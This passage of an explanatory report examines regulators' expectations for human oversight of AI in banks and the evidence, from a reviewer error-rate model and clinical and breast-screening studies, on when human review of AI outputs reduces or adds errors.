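The OCC ties the strength of controls to the harm a system could do. A simple agent that can start transactions may be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC's illustrative scheme has four tiers, from Tier 1, the most critical, to Tier 4, the least risky. Real-time credit decisions are in Tier 1, and lending in which AI assists the underwriter is in Tier 2, according to The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). The scheme also scores explainability, based on whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for an adverse action notice. This is a more practical test than whether anyone understands the model, because it specifies who needs the explanation and for what.

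When a person reviews individual cases, the OCC wants that reviewer to have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject the AI's output. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* (2026) reports the OCC's warning that an approval amounting to little more than a click may not be meaningful oversight.

Many agents act too often for people to review every case. If an agent makes 10,000 payments a day and a proper check takes two minutes, the bank needs more than 40 people working eight-hour shifts to check them all. It could instead have people check only large or unusual payments and let the agent make the rest under live supervision. The OCC wants the degree of human involvement to depend on how autonomous the agent is, how much harm its actions could do and how easily the bank could reverse them.

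A supervisor may miss the problem, because an agent can do the wrong thing without crashing or showing an error message. The OCC therefore suggests controls that work without anyone's attention, such as restricted permissions, limits on the number of actions in a given time and circuit breakers that halt the agent automatically. A cap of £500 on each payment protects customers even if the supervisor isn't watching. When an agent does go wrong, banks may trace everyone it affected, assess the harm to each person and verify that they have put it right, which would do more for customers than anything in the April guidance or the proposal for finance.

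Validation also becomes harder, because a generative system may answer the same question differently each time and the vendor may change the underlying model. Steptoe notes that the OCC recognizes that testing at one point in time may be insufficient, so the bank has to keep testing after launch. The bank also has to know when the vendor changes the model, and the OCC suggests that banks consider whether their contracts require vendors to notify them in advance.

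### The British dispute over guidance

Britain has kept its existing rules and debated how they apply to AI. In a report published on 20 January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for a wait-and-see approach and warned of serious harm to consumers and the financial system. According to the law firm Linklaters (2026), the committee recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive and practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how the rules on consumer protection and individual accountability apply to AI. It also recommended that the FCA and the Bank of England run stress tests for market shocks that AI might cause, and that the Treasury bring major AI and cloud providers under its regime for critical suppliers.

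The last of these recommendations would help managers whose banks are too small to make a dominant AI vendor answer their questions.

Many firms were wary of more guidance. Linklaters reports the view that firms would have to treat any AI guidelines as rules, on top of the extensive rules they already follow. TheCityUK, an industry lobby group, found its members divided. Some wanted non-binding examples for particular uses of AI, especially where unregulated technology companies were involved, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a problem.

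In March the FCA agreed to publish examples of good and poor practice. By June it had ruled out new AI regulations and said it would rely on the Consumer Duty and the SM&CR, according to FOW (2026), a trade publication. The Mills Review, which the FCA's board had commissioned, followed on 6 July. It examined how AI could reshape retail finance by 2030 and distinguished five levels of autonomy. The level of autonomy matters for accountability because the reasonable steps for a tool that drafts advice differ from those for an agent that invests a customer's savings. The FCA is implementing six of the review's seven priority recommendations through testing and monitoring with firms, without further consultation.

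The FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026) on 19 October. The report draws on the FCA's supervision of firms and on its AI Lab, where firms can test their systems with the regulator. It contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements, a point the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses in *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). In a joint survey by the FCA and the Bank of England, 86 per cent of firms used AI, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

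The FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to take reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their own areas, and to seek information and expertise where needed. It wants human oversight to be more than a box-ticking exercise. It found that some firms had started using AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision, and the firms could not fully close the gaps in accountability afterwards, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). One firm had set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses in advance, similar to the review committees that Buckley and colleagues recommended.

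The FCA also accepts that firms may not always be able to explain complex systems in technical detail. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), it would rather customers know when a firm is using AI, what part the AI plays, what its limits are and what they can do if something goes wrong. This is realistic, but a customer could learn all of this and still not know why the bank refused them a loan.

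David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained a month later that the findings shed little light on what the regulator expects. His *AI exposes senior management accountability gap* (2026) links AI to a gap in senior managers' accountability. He has a point about reasonable steps, because "seek expertise where needed" does not specify how much testing is enough or whether managers may use a model whose developers cannot explain it. The Treasury Committee had asked for comprehensive guidance, and the FCA responded before the committee's deadline, but with illustrations.

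If the FCA gave more precise guidance, such as a list of ten steps, managers would have good reason to complete and document those ten and stop there, even when a particular system needed an eleventh. The current uncertainty is easier to defend if managers can at least learn from decided cases. There is one on suppliers' assurances, the TSB case, but none yet on the testing of a model.

Parliament may also change the regime itself through the Financial Services and Markets Bill, which would remove the more prescriptive SM&CR requirements from statute. The bill had reached committee stage in the House of Lords when Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) appeared in July. The firm expected the bill to become law by the end of the year but thought political changes might interfere. The effect on accountability for AI will depend on which requirements are removed and what the regulators put in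 their place. The case against Abarca relied on documents that made him responsible for one supplier, and vaguer records would make a similar case harder to prove.

### A first case about AI

No British regulator appears to have sanctioned a senior manager over an AI system, but the action against Abarca suggests how such a case might go. A bank might buy a credit model that the vendor updates every week, and after one update the model might start rejecting self-employed people who would have repaid. If the responsible manager had accepted the vendor's assurances and ignored a rise in complaints, the regulator could reuse much of the PRA's reasoning.

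The regulator would have a much harder case if the manager had commissioned independent validation and acted on the results, but nobody had thought to test the model on self-employed applicants. It would have to argue that a reasonable manager would have thought of it. Common practice will influence the answer, because the PRA judged Abarca against the range of reasonable responses for someone in his post. If most banks test their models poorly, poor testing may fall within that range. The FCA's examples could help the regulator even though they aren't binding, since a manager who ignored them would find it harder to claim that better practice was unknown.

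The delay before enforcement would also be a problem. The PRA fined Abarca almost five years after the migration. In that time, a vendor that updated its model weekly would release about 260 versions. Investigators would need to know which version refused which applicants and what the manager knew about it, and they could establish neither unless the bank had kept the old versions and test results.

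Experience in finance shows that a regulator can punish an executive for taking a supplier's word about technology the executive did not build. Banks' validation methods can also expose errors in an opaque model if the bank eventually learns the right answer. It is still unknown whether fear of a fine makes managers order more of this testing. No case has established what a manager must do about an AI agent. The American guidance on validation no longer applies to agents, and the FCA is still planning a framework for them.

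## When a human reviewer reduces errors

When a bank has people check an AI system's outputs, they need to correct more errors than they introduce. Reviewers do both, because someone who can overturn the system's refusals will sometimes overturn a correct one. Whether they reduce errors overall depends on the system's accuracy as well as their skill, so a reviewer who reduces one system's errors may add errors to a more accurate system's outputs.

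### Corrected errors and spoiled outputs

Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong. Let *d* be the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils by overriding them. The errors that remain after review are the wrong outputs the reviewer missed and the right ones the reviewer spoiled:

error rate after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

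Review helps only if this is lower than e, which requires d/f to exceed (1 − e)/e. That is, the rate at which the reviewer catches errors, divided by the rate at which they spoil correct outputs, must exceed the number of correct outputs per incorrect one.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40 per cent of wrong outputs and spoils 2 per cent of right ones. If the system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, 1,000 outputs contain 50 errors. The reviewer corrects 20 of them but spoils 19 of the 950 right outputs, which leaves 49 errors and cuts the error rate only from 5 to 4.9 per cent. If the vendor then improves the system so that it is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, the same reviewer corrects 8 of the 20 errors but spoils about 20 of the 980 right outputs. That leaves about 32 errors, so review raises the error rate from 2 to about 3.2 per cent.

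| AI error rate (e) | d/f needed to break even | Error rate after review (d = 40%, f = 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 13.6% |
| 10% | 9 | 7.8% |
| 5% | 19 | 4.9% |
| 2% | 49 | 3.2% |
| 1% | 99 | 2.6% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. A more accurate system leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs that the reviewer could wrongly change, so the reviewer must be better at telling the two apart to reduce errors overall. At the other extreme, Michigan's fraud system was wrong more than half the time when no one reviewed its outputs.

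When one kind of error does more harm than the other, the break-even d/f is (1 − e)/e multiplied by the harm from a spoiled output and divided by the harm from a missed error. At an AI error rate of 2 per cent, the reviewer above is worth having if a missed error does more than about two and a half times as much harm as a spoiled output.

People may disagree about how much each of these errors matters. Suppose a bank has staff review only the loan applications that its AI refuses. If a reviewer misses a wrong refusal, a good borrower goes without a loan. If the reviewer overturns a correct refusal, the bank lends money it will not get back. A bank that counts only its own losses might end a review its applicants would want to keep.

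The consequences of mistakes also affect how readily a reviewer should step in. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, in which a person intervenes after gathering enough evidence that something is wrong. In the simplest mathematical version of this theory, the reviewer who catches 40 per cent of errors and spoils 2 per cent of correct outputs could demand less evidence, and would then catch about 70 per cent and spoil 10 per cent. If the same reviewer demanded much more evidence, they would catch about 10 per cent and spoil 0.1 per cent. That would lower the error rate of the system that starts at 2 per cent, but only to 1.9 per cent. Telling staff to override more often reduces how much evidence they demand but doesn't make them better at recognising errors.

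### What a reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set out four conditions that a person must meet to oversee an AI system effectively. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and they treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. Although the conditions concern the person, each affects d and f.

*Causal power* means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone who oversees a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone who oversees a tool for ranking university applicants may need only the ability to disregard its ranking. If a reviewer lacks this power, d and f are both zero and the error rate stays at e. If an organisation ignores a random half of a reviewer's overrides, it halves both d and f. Their ratio stays the same, so a good reviewer still helps,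 but only half as much.

*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose the right response. Of the conditions, it most clearly raises d and lowers f together. The reviewer may know about the system, such as the kinds of case it tends to get wrong, or about the case itself. For example, an experienced loan officer might know that a seasonal business often has three bad months, and so recognise a wrong refusal without understanding the model.

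*Self-control* means being able to decide on an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. Inattention mainly lowers d. It may also lower f if the reviewer approves everything, or raise it if a tired reviewer misreads the file. Accurate systems make inattention worse, because people have good reason to attend to other things when a system rarely fails. In the bottom rows of the table, d might therefore be lower than the 40 per cent shown.

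*Fitting intentions* means wanting to do the job properly. A racist who oversees university admissions could override the system whenever it ranked people of colour highly, which would raise f. Bored staff may also override outputs to feel needed. Conflicting duties can lower d, as when a hiring manager has to correct unfairness but also invite only the candidates who look best on paper.

Sterz and colleagues suggest that accountability can make people pay closer attention, because they must justify their conduct. But if they have to file a report after every override, they may leave a wrong output alone because they cannot easily explain their objection. This matters for the approach taken in finance, since a manager who fears a sanction may demand more paperwork from reviewers. If only overrides require paperwork, reviewers have a reason to accept the machine's output.

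According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. A reviewer who lacks power or knowledge is therefore both ineffective and hard to blame fairly. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash when they had no meaningful choice.

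Gaube and colleagues build on these conditions but ask more of the organisation. In their framework, monitoring requires the relevant information to be available, noticeable and correctly interpreted. This divides epistemic access into parts that a firm can check separately. To intervene, a person must be able to act, and the action must be feasible at the time. Self-control and intentions are less prominent than in the earlier paper because the framework counts willingness as part of the ability to act and treats lapses of attention as an obstacle to noticing information.

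They also judge effectiveness by whether oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, whereas Sterz and colleagues judge it by the four conditions. A well-informed, attentive and well-meaning reviewer with full authority would meet those conditions but could still make a very accurate system worse. Gaube and colleagues deal with this by distinguishing error detection, which depends mainly on d, from a more demanding goal they call synergy, which also requires people to leave good outputs alone. Their framework also includes oversight of the system as a whole. Developers who notice a pattern in the overrides and retrain the model can lower e, which reviewers of single cases cannot do.

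### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known synthesis. It covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 measurements of how people and AI performed separately and together. In more than 95 per cent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results bear directly on case review.

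On average, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). They did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. AI therefore helped people, but in the typical experiment people did not help enough to justify combining them with an AI that outperformed them.

The average combines gains and losses. Where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of earlier experiments in which an AI was 73 per cent accurate at two different tasks. People identified 55 per cent of fake hotel reviews correctly on their own and 69 per cent with the AI, so involving them raised the error rate from the AI's 27 per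 cent to 31 per cent. They classified 81 per cent of bird pictures correctly on their own and 90 per cent with the AI, which cut the error rate from 27 per cent to 10 per cent. This is probably because people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

These results are now a baseline, because they varied widely between studies and AI has improved since mid-2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the same meta-analysis found no overall effect when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of earlier studies, found that human–AI combinations did relatively better when people received feedback on outcomes. When people were given explanations of the AI's outputs, results tended to be positive with feedback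 and clearly negative without it.

In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled studies of AI tools that explain their outputs. People performed better with these tools than without any support, but the explanations added little to the benefit of seeing the AI's output alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains. An explanation can show a reviewer what the AI relied on, but the reviewer still needs experience of when such outputs are wrong.

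In some newer experiments, reviewers missed errors, while in others they made good outputs worse. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. The AI was wrong on 76 of them, so human judgement should have been most valuable here. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy on the questions the AI got right, but not meaningfully on those it got wrong. This pattern did not appear when people instead answered parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers.

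Stubbornness may nevertheless be more common than deference. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review which found that people relied on AI too little more often than too much, though this varied substantially with context. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves the condition derived above, that final decisions beat the AI only if people correct more outputs than they spoil. In three of the seven clinical data sets it examines, clinicians and AI together beat either alone. The paper calls the other four cases a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But its counts suggest stubbornness instead, since in all four the clinicians kept a wrong answer against a right output far more often than they gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

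The clinicians in these data sets had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) recommends this kind of procedure because it can stop people from deferring too readily. The procedure should raise d, but the clinical counts suggest that it can also raise f, because people become attached to their first decision.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) found a modest gain from review in court work. The study randomly assigned 66 law students to check debt collection cases in which the debtor had not responded, either with or without an AI assistant. The assistant stated whether the file met each legal requirement and cited the passages or tables it relied on, so the students could check the source instead of trusting the system's reasoning.

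The students' error rate, averaged across the seven requirements, was 11.6 per cent without the assistant and 6.3 per cent with it. The assistant alone was wrong in 7.4 per cent of cases. At that rate, a reviewer helps only if d/f is above 12.5, and the students' ratio appears to have been higher. If they caught 60 per cent of the assistant's errors, for instance, they must have spoiled about 3.6 per cent of its right answers. But the gain over the assistant alone was not statistically significant, and on one requirement the students made its results slightly worse. They had up to ten minutes for each case, more than twice what court staff spend on average.

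### Sending the reviewer only some of the cases

A firm can have people review only some of a system's outputs. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen minimum probability. If the set has only one answer, the system uses it, and otherwise a person chooses. For certain tasks, people who could choose only from the proposed set made more accurate decisions.

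This kind of selection can help because it raises e among the cases the reviewer sees. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 wrong. It flags 1,000 of them as uncertain, and these contain 120 of the errors. A reviewer with a d of 40 per cent and an f of 2 per cent would leave about 90 errors in the flagged cases. With the 80 errors in the unflagged cases, the total would be about 170, or 1.7 per cent of all decisions. If the same person had reviewed everything, the error rate would have risen from 2 per cent to 3.2 per cent.

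The example assumes that d stays at 40 per cent for hard cases, but the experiment with 122 low-confidence questions gives reason to doubt this. Selection also fails if the system is wrong but reports high confidence, since those errors never reach a person.

Choosing which of an AI's decisions to check may at least make a reviewer's work more tolerable. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches that used their judgement, such as looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline grades.

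### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policy documents from around the world. According to Sterz and colleagues' summary of his work, many of these policies restrict fully automated decisions or require human discretion, although there is little evidence that people can reliably improve on an algorithm's results. He also argues that human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of a bad algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it, and the public may think the problem is under control. Green wants institutions to show, before they adopt a system, that people can do the oversight proposed for it.

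Critics of oversight have noted an irony in such policies. Organisations often buy AI because they expect it to make better decisions than their staff, then appoint the same staff to catch its mistakes.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. People have caught errors by automated systems in several studies, and researchers are learning which conditions help them do so. Since lawmakers require oversight anyway, working out what would make it effective is also useful. The law students' results support this reply, because they came from a tool designed to make checking easy. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise conclude that their findings show a need for better ways of combining people with AI, and do not show that combining them is a bad idea.

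These replies answer Green's claim about human ability better than his claim about legitimacy. A system that is wrong 30 per cent of the time would still be wrong about 19 per cent of the time after review by the reviewer in the table. The agency could truthfully say that review had removed more than a third of the errors, which might help it keep a system it should have scrapped. Green's demand for evidence in advance addresses this problem only if the agency must also show that the remaining error rate is acceptable.

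His demand also fits the proposal for finance. A named manager could be responsible for showing through tests that review works, and a regulator could treat a lack of tests as a failure to take reasonable steps.

### How to measure d and f

A firm cannot learn from published experiments how well its own reviewers perform. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on oversight is either largely conceptual or based on controlled, mostly artificial checking tasks. The firm therefore has to measure d and f on its own cases, and it also needs to know e.

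Many firms already record how often reviewers override the AI, but the override rate alone is a poor measure of whether reviewers reduce errors. Suppose three people each review 1,000 outputs, 50 of which are wrong, and each overrides 39. The first overrides only wrong outputs, which leaves 11 errors. The second overrides 20 wrong outputs and 19 right ones, which leaves 49. The third overrides only right outputs, which leaves 89. All three have an override rate of 3.9 per cent. If the rate later falls, the system may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped paying attention.

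One way to measure d is to plant known errors among the cases. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgement in science, starts by establishing the right answer independently and preserving a verified reference. The tester then introduces a single known error and compares how well it is detected under neutral conditions and under an explicit instruction to audit. A firm could adapt this by putting altered outputs into the reviewers' ordinary queue, without telling them which ones, and withdrawing any they approve before it takes effect. The firm would also have to include outputs known to be right, because f cannot be measured from planted errors. The results will overstate the reviewers' performance if the planted errors are more obvious than real ones, or if reviewers are more alert because they know they are being tested.

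In a blind second reading, another qualified person decides a random sample of real cases without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision. The sample must include outputs that the reviewer accepted, because only those can contain errors the reviewer missed. Worledge and colleagues did something similar with past decisions that the Los Angeles court made without the AI assistant. In a sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court had not rejected any on the requirements the researchers studied, but the re-reading found six with defects that should have prevented judgment.

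Second readers also make mistakes. In the court study, pairs of trained readers agreed on 88 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the requirement. If a second reader is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the reviewer changes only 2 per cent of correct outputs to wrong ones, most of the errors the reviewer appears to introduce will be the second reader's own. Worledge and colleagues therefore had three people read each case and took the majority view.

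A firm can also compare decisions with what happened later. If a reviewer overturns a loan refusal and the borrower repays, the override was probably right. But a firm cannot calculate d from overridden cases alone, because they leave out the errors the reviewer accepted. The second of the three reviewers above was right in 20 of 39 overrides but also accepted 30 errors. To find the wrong loan refusals that reviewers accepted, a firm would need the same trial lending as it would to validate a credit model.

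Whatever the method, the firm needs a large sample, because f is small and small changes in it have a large effect on d/f. Suppose a reviewer catches 20 of 50 planted errors and spoils 10 of 500 right outputs. The firm would estimate d at 40 per cent and f at 2 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 28 to 54 per cent for d and 1.1 to 3.6 per cent for f. At the extremes of those intervals, d/f could be as low as about 8 or as high as about 49. A system with a 5 per cent error rate needs a ratio above 19, so even after 550 test cases the firm would not know whether its reviewer was making the system better or worse.

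## Doctors checking AI diagnoses

Medicine has the best measurements of expert review, because a biopsy or a later diagnosis often shows whether the doctor or the AI was right. Breast screening has produced the largest studies. Cancer registries eventually record many of the tumours that screening missed. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), which gives researchers an established human standard for comparison.

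### From mammogram to recall

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the workflow of MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. After a radiographer takes the images, an AI system called Transpara gives the examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads examinations that score 1 to 9, and two read those that score 10.

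The radiologist sees the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marks suspicious areas, which the radiologist switches on after first reading the images without them. The radiologist can clear the woman, recall her for further tests or refer a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decide together. Radiologists in the trial were told to recall women in the top 1 per cent of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

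Opacity causes more trouble when the software gives a scan a low score than when it marks an area. A radiologist can look at a marked area and judge it without knowing why the software marked it. A low score comes without marks, so the radiologist would have to search the whole image to refute it. The score also determines whether a second radiologist looks at the scan, and nobody reviews that decision.

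Updating an AI model can change what its scores mean. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a model that scores mammograms on a scale up to 10. The older version gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5 per cent. If a clinic used MASAI's rule, installing the new version would change which women got a second reader, and a radiologist could not detect that change from a single scan.

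### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard double reading without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. Lång and colleagues published a safety check after the first 80,000 women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported cancer detection and workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added interval cancers, those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening round.

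| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Scan readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

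Radiologists with AI support found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings, and recalled almost the same number of healthy women. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced fewer missed cancers with AI support, 82 interval cancers against 93. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial did meet its aim of showing that AI-supported reading would not increase interval cancers by more than 20 per cent.

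Some of the additional cancers may not have needed treatment. Radiologists found 68 in situ cancers (which have not invaded the surrounding tissue) with AI support and 45 without it. Some in situ cancers never become dangerous, although the trial found no increase in the lowest-grade kind. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. It used one AI product and one make of X-ray machine, and 16 mostly experienced radiologists at one unit read all the scans. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University.

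### The German study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists read every scan, and each could choose whether to use software from Vara. The software tagged more than half of the scans as normal. Its safety net feature showed an alert, with the suspicious area marked, when a radiologist judged a scan clear that it had rated highly suspicious. The radiologist could then change the decision or keep it.

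After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of the two used the software and 5.7 when neither did, an increase of 17.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, not a significant difference.

These results depend heavily on the adjustment, because PRAIM did not assign scans at random. Some radiologists read the scans tagged normal in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which moved suspicious cases into the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be in either group. Before the correction, the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.0 in the comparison group, and the AI group had the higher recall rate. Reassuringly, the corrected analysis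 found almost no effect of AI in a test where there should have been none. However, at least one of the paper's authors worked for Vara, and interval cancers had yet to be counted.

### What the radiologists contributed

In both studies, radiologists still decided whom to recall. Neither study had a group in which AI decided alone, so they measured the effect of giving radiologists AI. They could not directly measure how much radiologists improve on AI's decisions, but some of their counts give an indication.

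In MASAI, the software flagged 655 examinations as extra high risk, and radiologists recalled only 38.9 per cent of these women, overruling about 400 flags. If every flag had triggered a recall, recalls would have risen by about 36 per cent, from 1,110 to roughly 1,510. Only 82 women in the AI group developed an interval cancer, so at least 318 of the 400 did not. A few of those may have had a tumour that the next screening round found, but most of the radiologists' decisions not to recall look correct.

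Radiologists added much less when they checked scans that the software rated safe. Among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7 in the first part of MASAI, they found six cancers and recalled 253 women who did not have cancer. Lång and colleagues assume a reading speed of 50 scans an hour, which works out to about 100 hours of reading for each cancer found. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged normal and recalled 1,885 women without cancer, about 94 such recalls for each cancer found.

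Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI, recalls would have been 15 per cent lower, and radiologists would have had 56.7 per cent less to read. These figures don't come from a trial, and radiologists might read the remaining scans differently if they knew the easy ones had been removed. Whether to keep checking the easy scans depends on how many needless recalls a screening programme will accept to find one more cancer, and on what else the radiologists could do with the time.

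An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to removing the human readers. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported that AI alone, and AI with one radiologist, did about as well as two radiologists. But the AI was alone only for the first reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an arrangement in which scans above a set risk score went to a consensus conference, which could still dismiss them. The MASAI figures suggest that radiologists are most useful for dismissing false alarms, so keeping the conference preserves much of their value.

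### When the AI is wrong

Because the AI in these studies was usually right, overall detection rates are a poor measure of how radiologists respond when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this by planting errors in the suggestions radiologists see. In the best-known experiment, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, after telling them that the suggested ratings came from a new AI system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), the first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

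Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated most mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

In the same figures, radiologists also did not follow about a fifth of the correct suggestions. Since 30 per cent of the suggestions were wrong, accepting all of them would have given an error rate of 30 per cent. The error formula from the previous section gives a final rate of 38 per cent for the inexperienced radiologists and about 29 per cent for the very experienced, so reviewing the suggestions made the inexperienced group less accurate and barely helped the very experienced one.

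The experiment used a pretend AI with a far higher error rate than products in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. It therefore shows that radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

Later work extended the result to cancers that the AI missed. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. But the result is directly relevant to scans with low scores, where a radiologist may search less thoroughly because the software has marked nothing.

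Warnings and explanations have not reliably stopped clinicians from following wrong AI advice. Clinicians reading chest X-rays followed such advice even after researchers told them that the system was unreliable, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found that explanations did not protect clinicians from the errors of biased models. A newer review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans with 82.5 per cent accuracy on their own and 87.7 per cent with AI. Adding a visual explanation of the AI's output raised accuracy to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further gain. However, that study measured overall accuracy, which might not change much even if explanations helped when the AI was wrong.

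Language models raise the same issue, but their output is harder to check because they offer a whole diagnosis in fluent prose. In a trial Sánchez describes, 44 doctors worked through six written cases and could consult a model. For about half of the doctors, the model's suggestions contained serious errors in three of the cases, and these doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in AI, which did not prevent the effect. Because the trial had no untrained group, it cannot show whether training reduced the effect.

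Doctors may respond to advice from an AI much as they do to advice from a person. When another experiment attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI or a human expert, diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount. A hospital might expect some of the same errors when a junior doctor consults a mistaken specialist, although the specialist will not give identical wrong advice to every doctor who asks, as an AI might.

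### When doctors discount good advice

Doctors can also lose the benefit of an AI system by rejecting correct outputs. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed complex written cases, half with GPT-4 and half with conventional resources only. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

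The trial did not measure why the doctors gained so little. They may have asked poor questions, held on to their first diagnosis or dismissed suggestions that contradicted it. The trial used only six cases, and the confidence interval allows for a benefit of up to eight percentage points. It also tested GPT-4, which is now an old model.

The clinical data sets described in the previous section provide firmer evidence of stubbornness, since clinicians often kept a wrong diagnosis after seeing a correct one. PRAIM may contain more such evidence. Radiologists there saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and rejected 1,156. The alerts they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues do not yet know whether the rejections were sensible or whether the radiologists missed some cancers they could have found. Later diagnoses should help to answer this.

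*Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* suggests that doctors may become reluctant to trust AI after they see it make mistakes or raise too many alerts. Showing doctors the AI's errors to reduce over-reliance may therefore also lead them to reject more of its correct outputs.

### Whether doctors keep their skill

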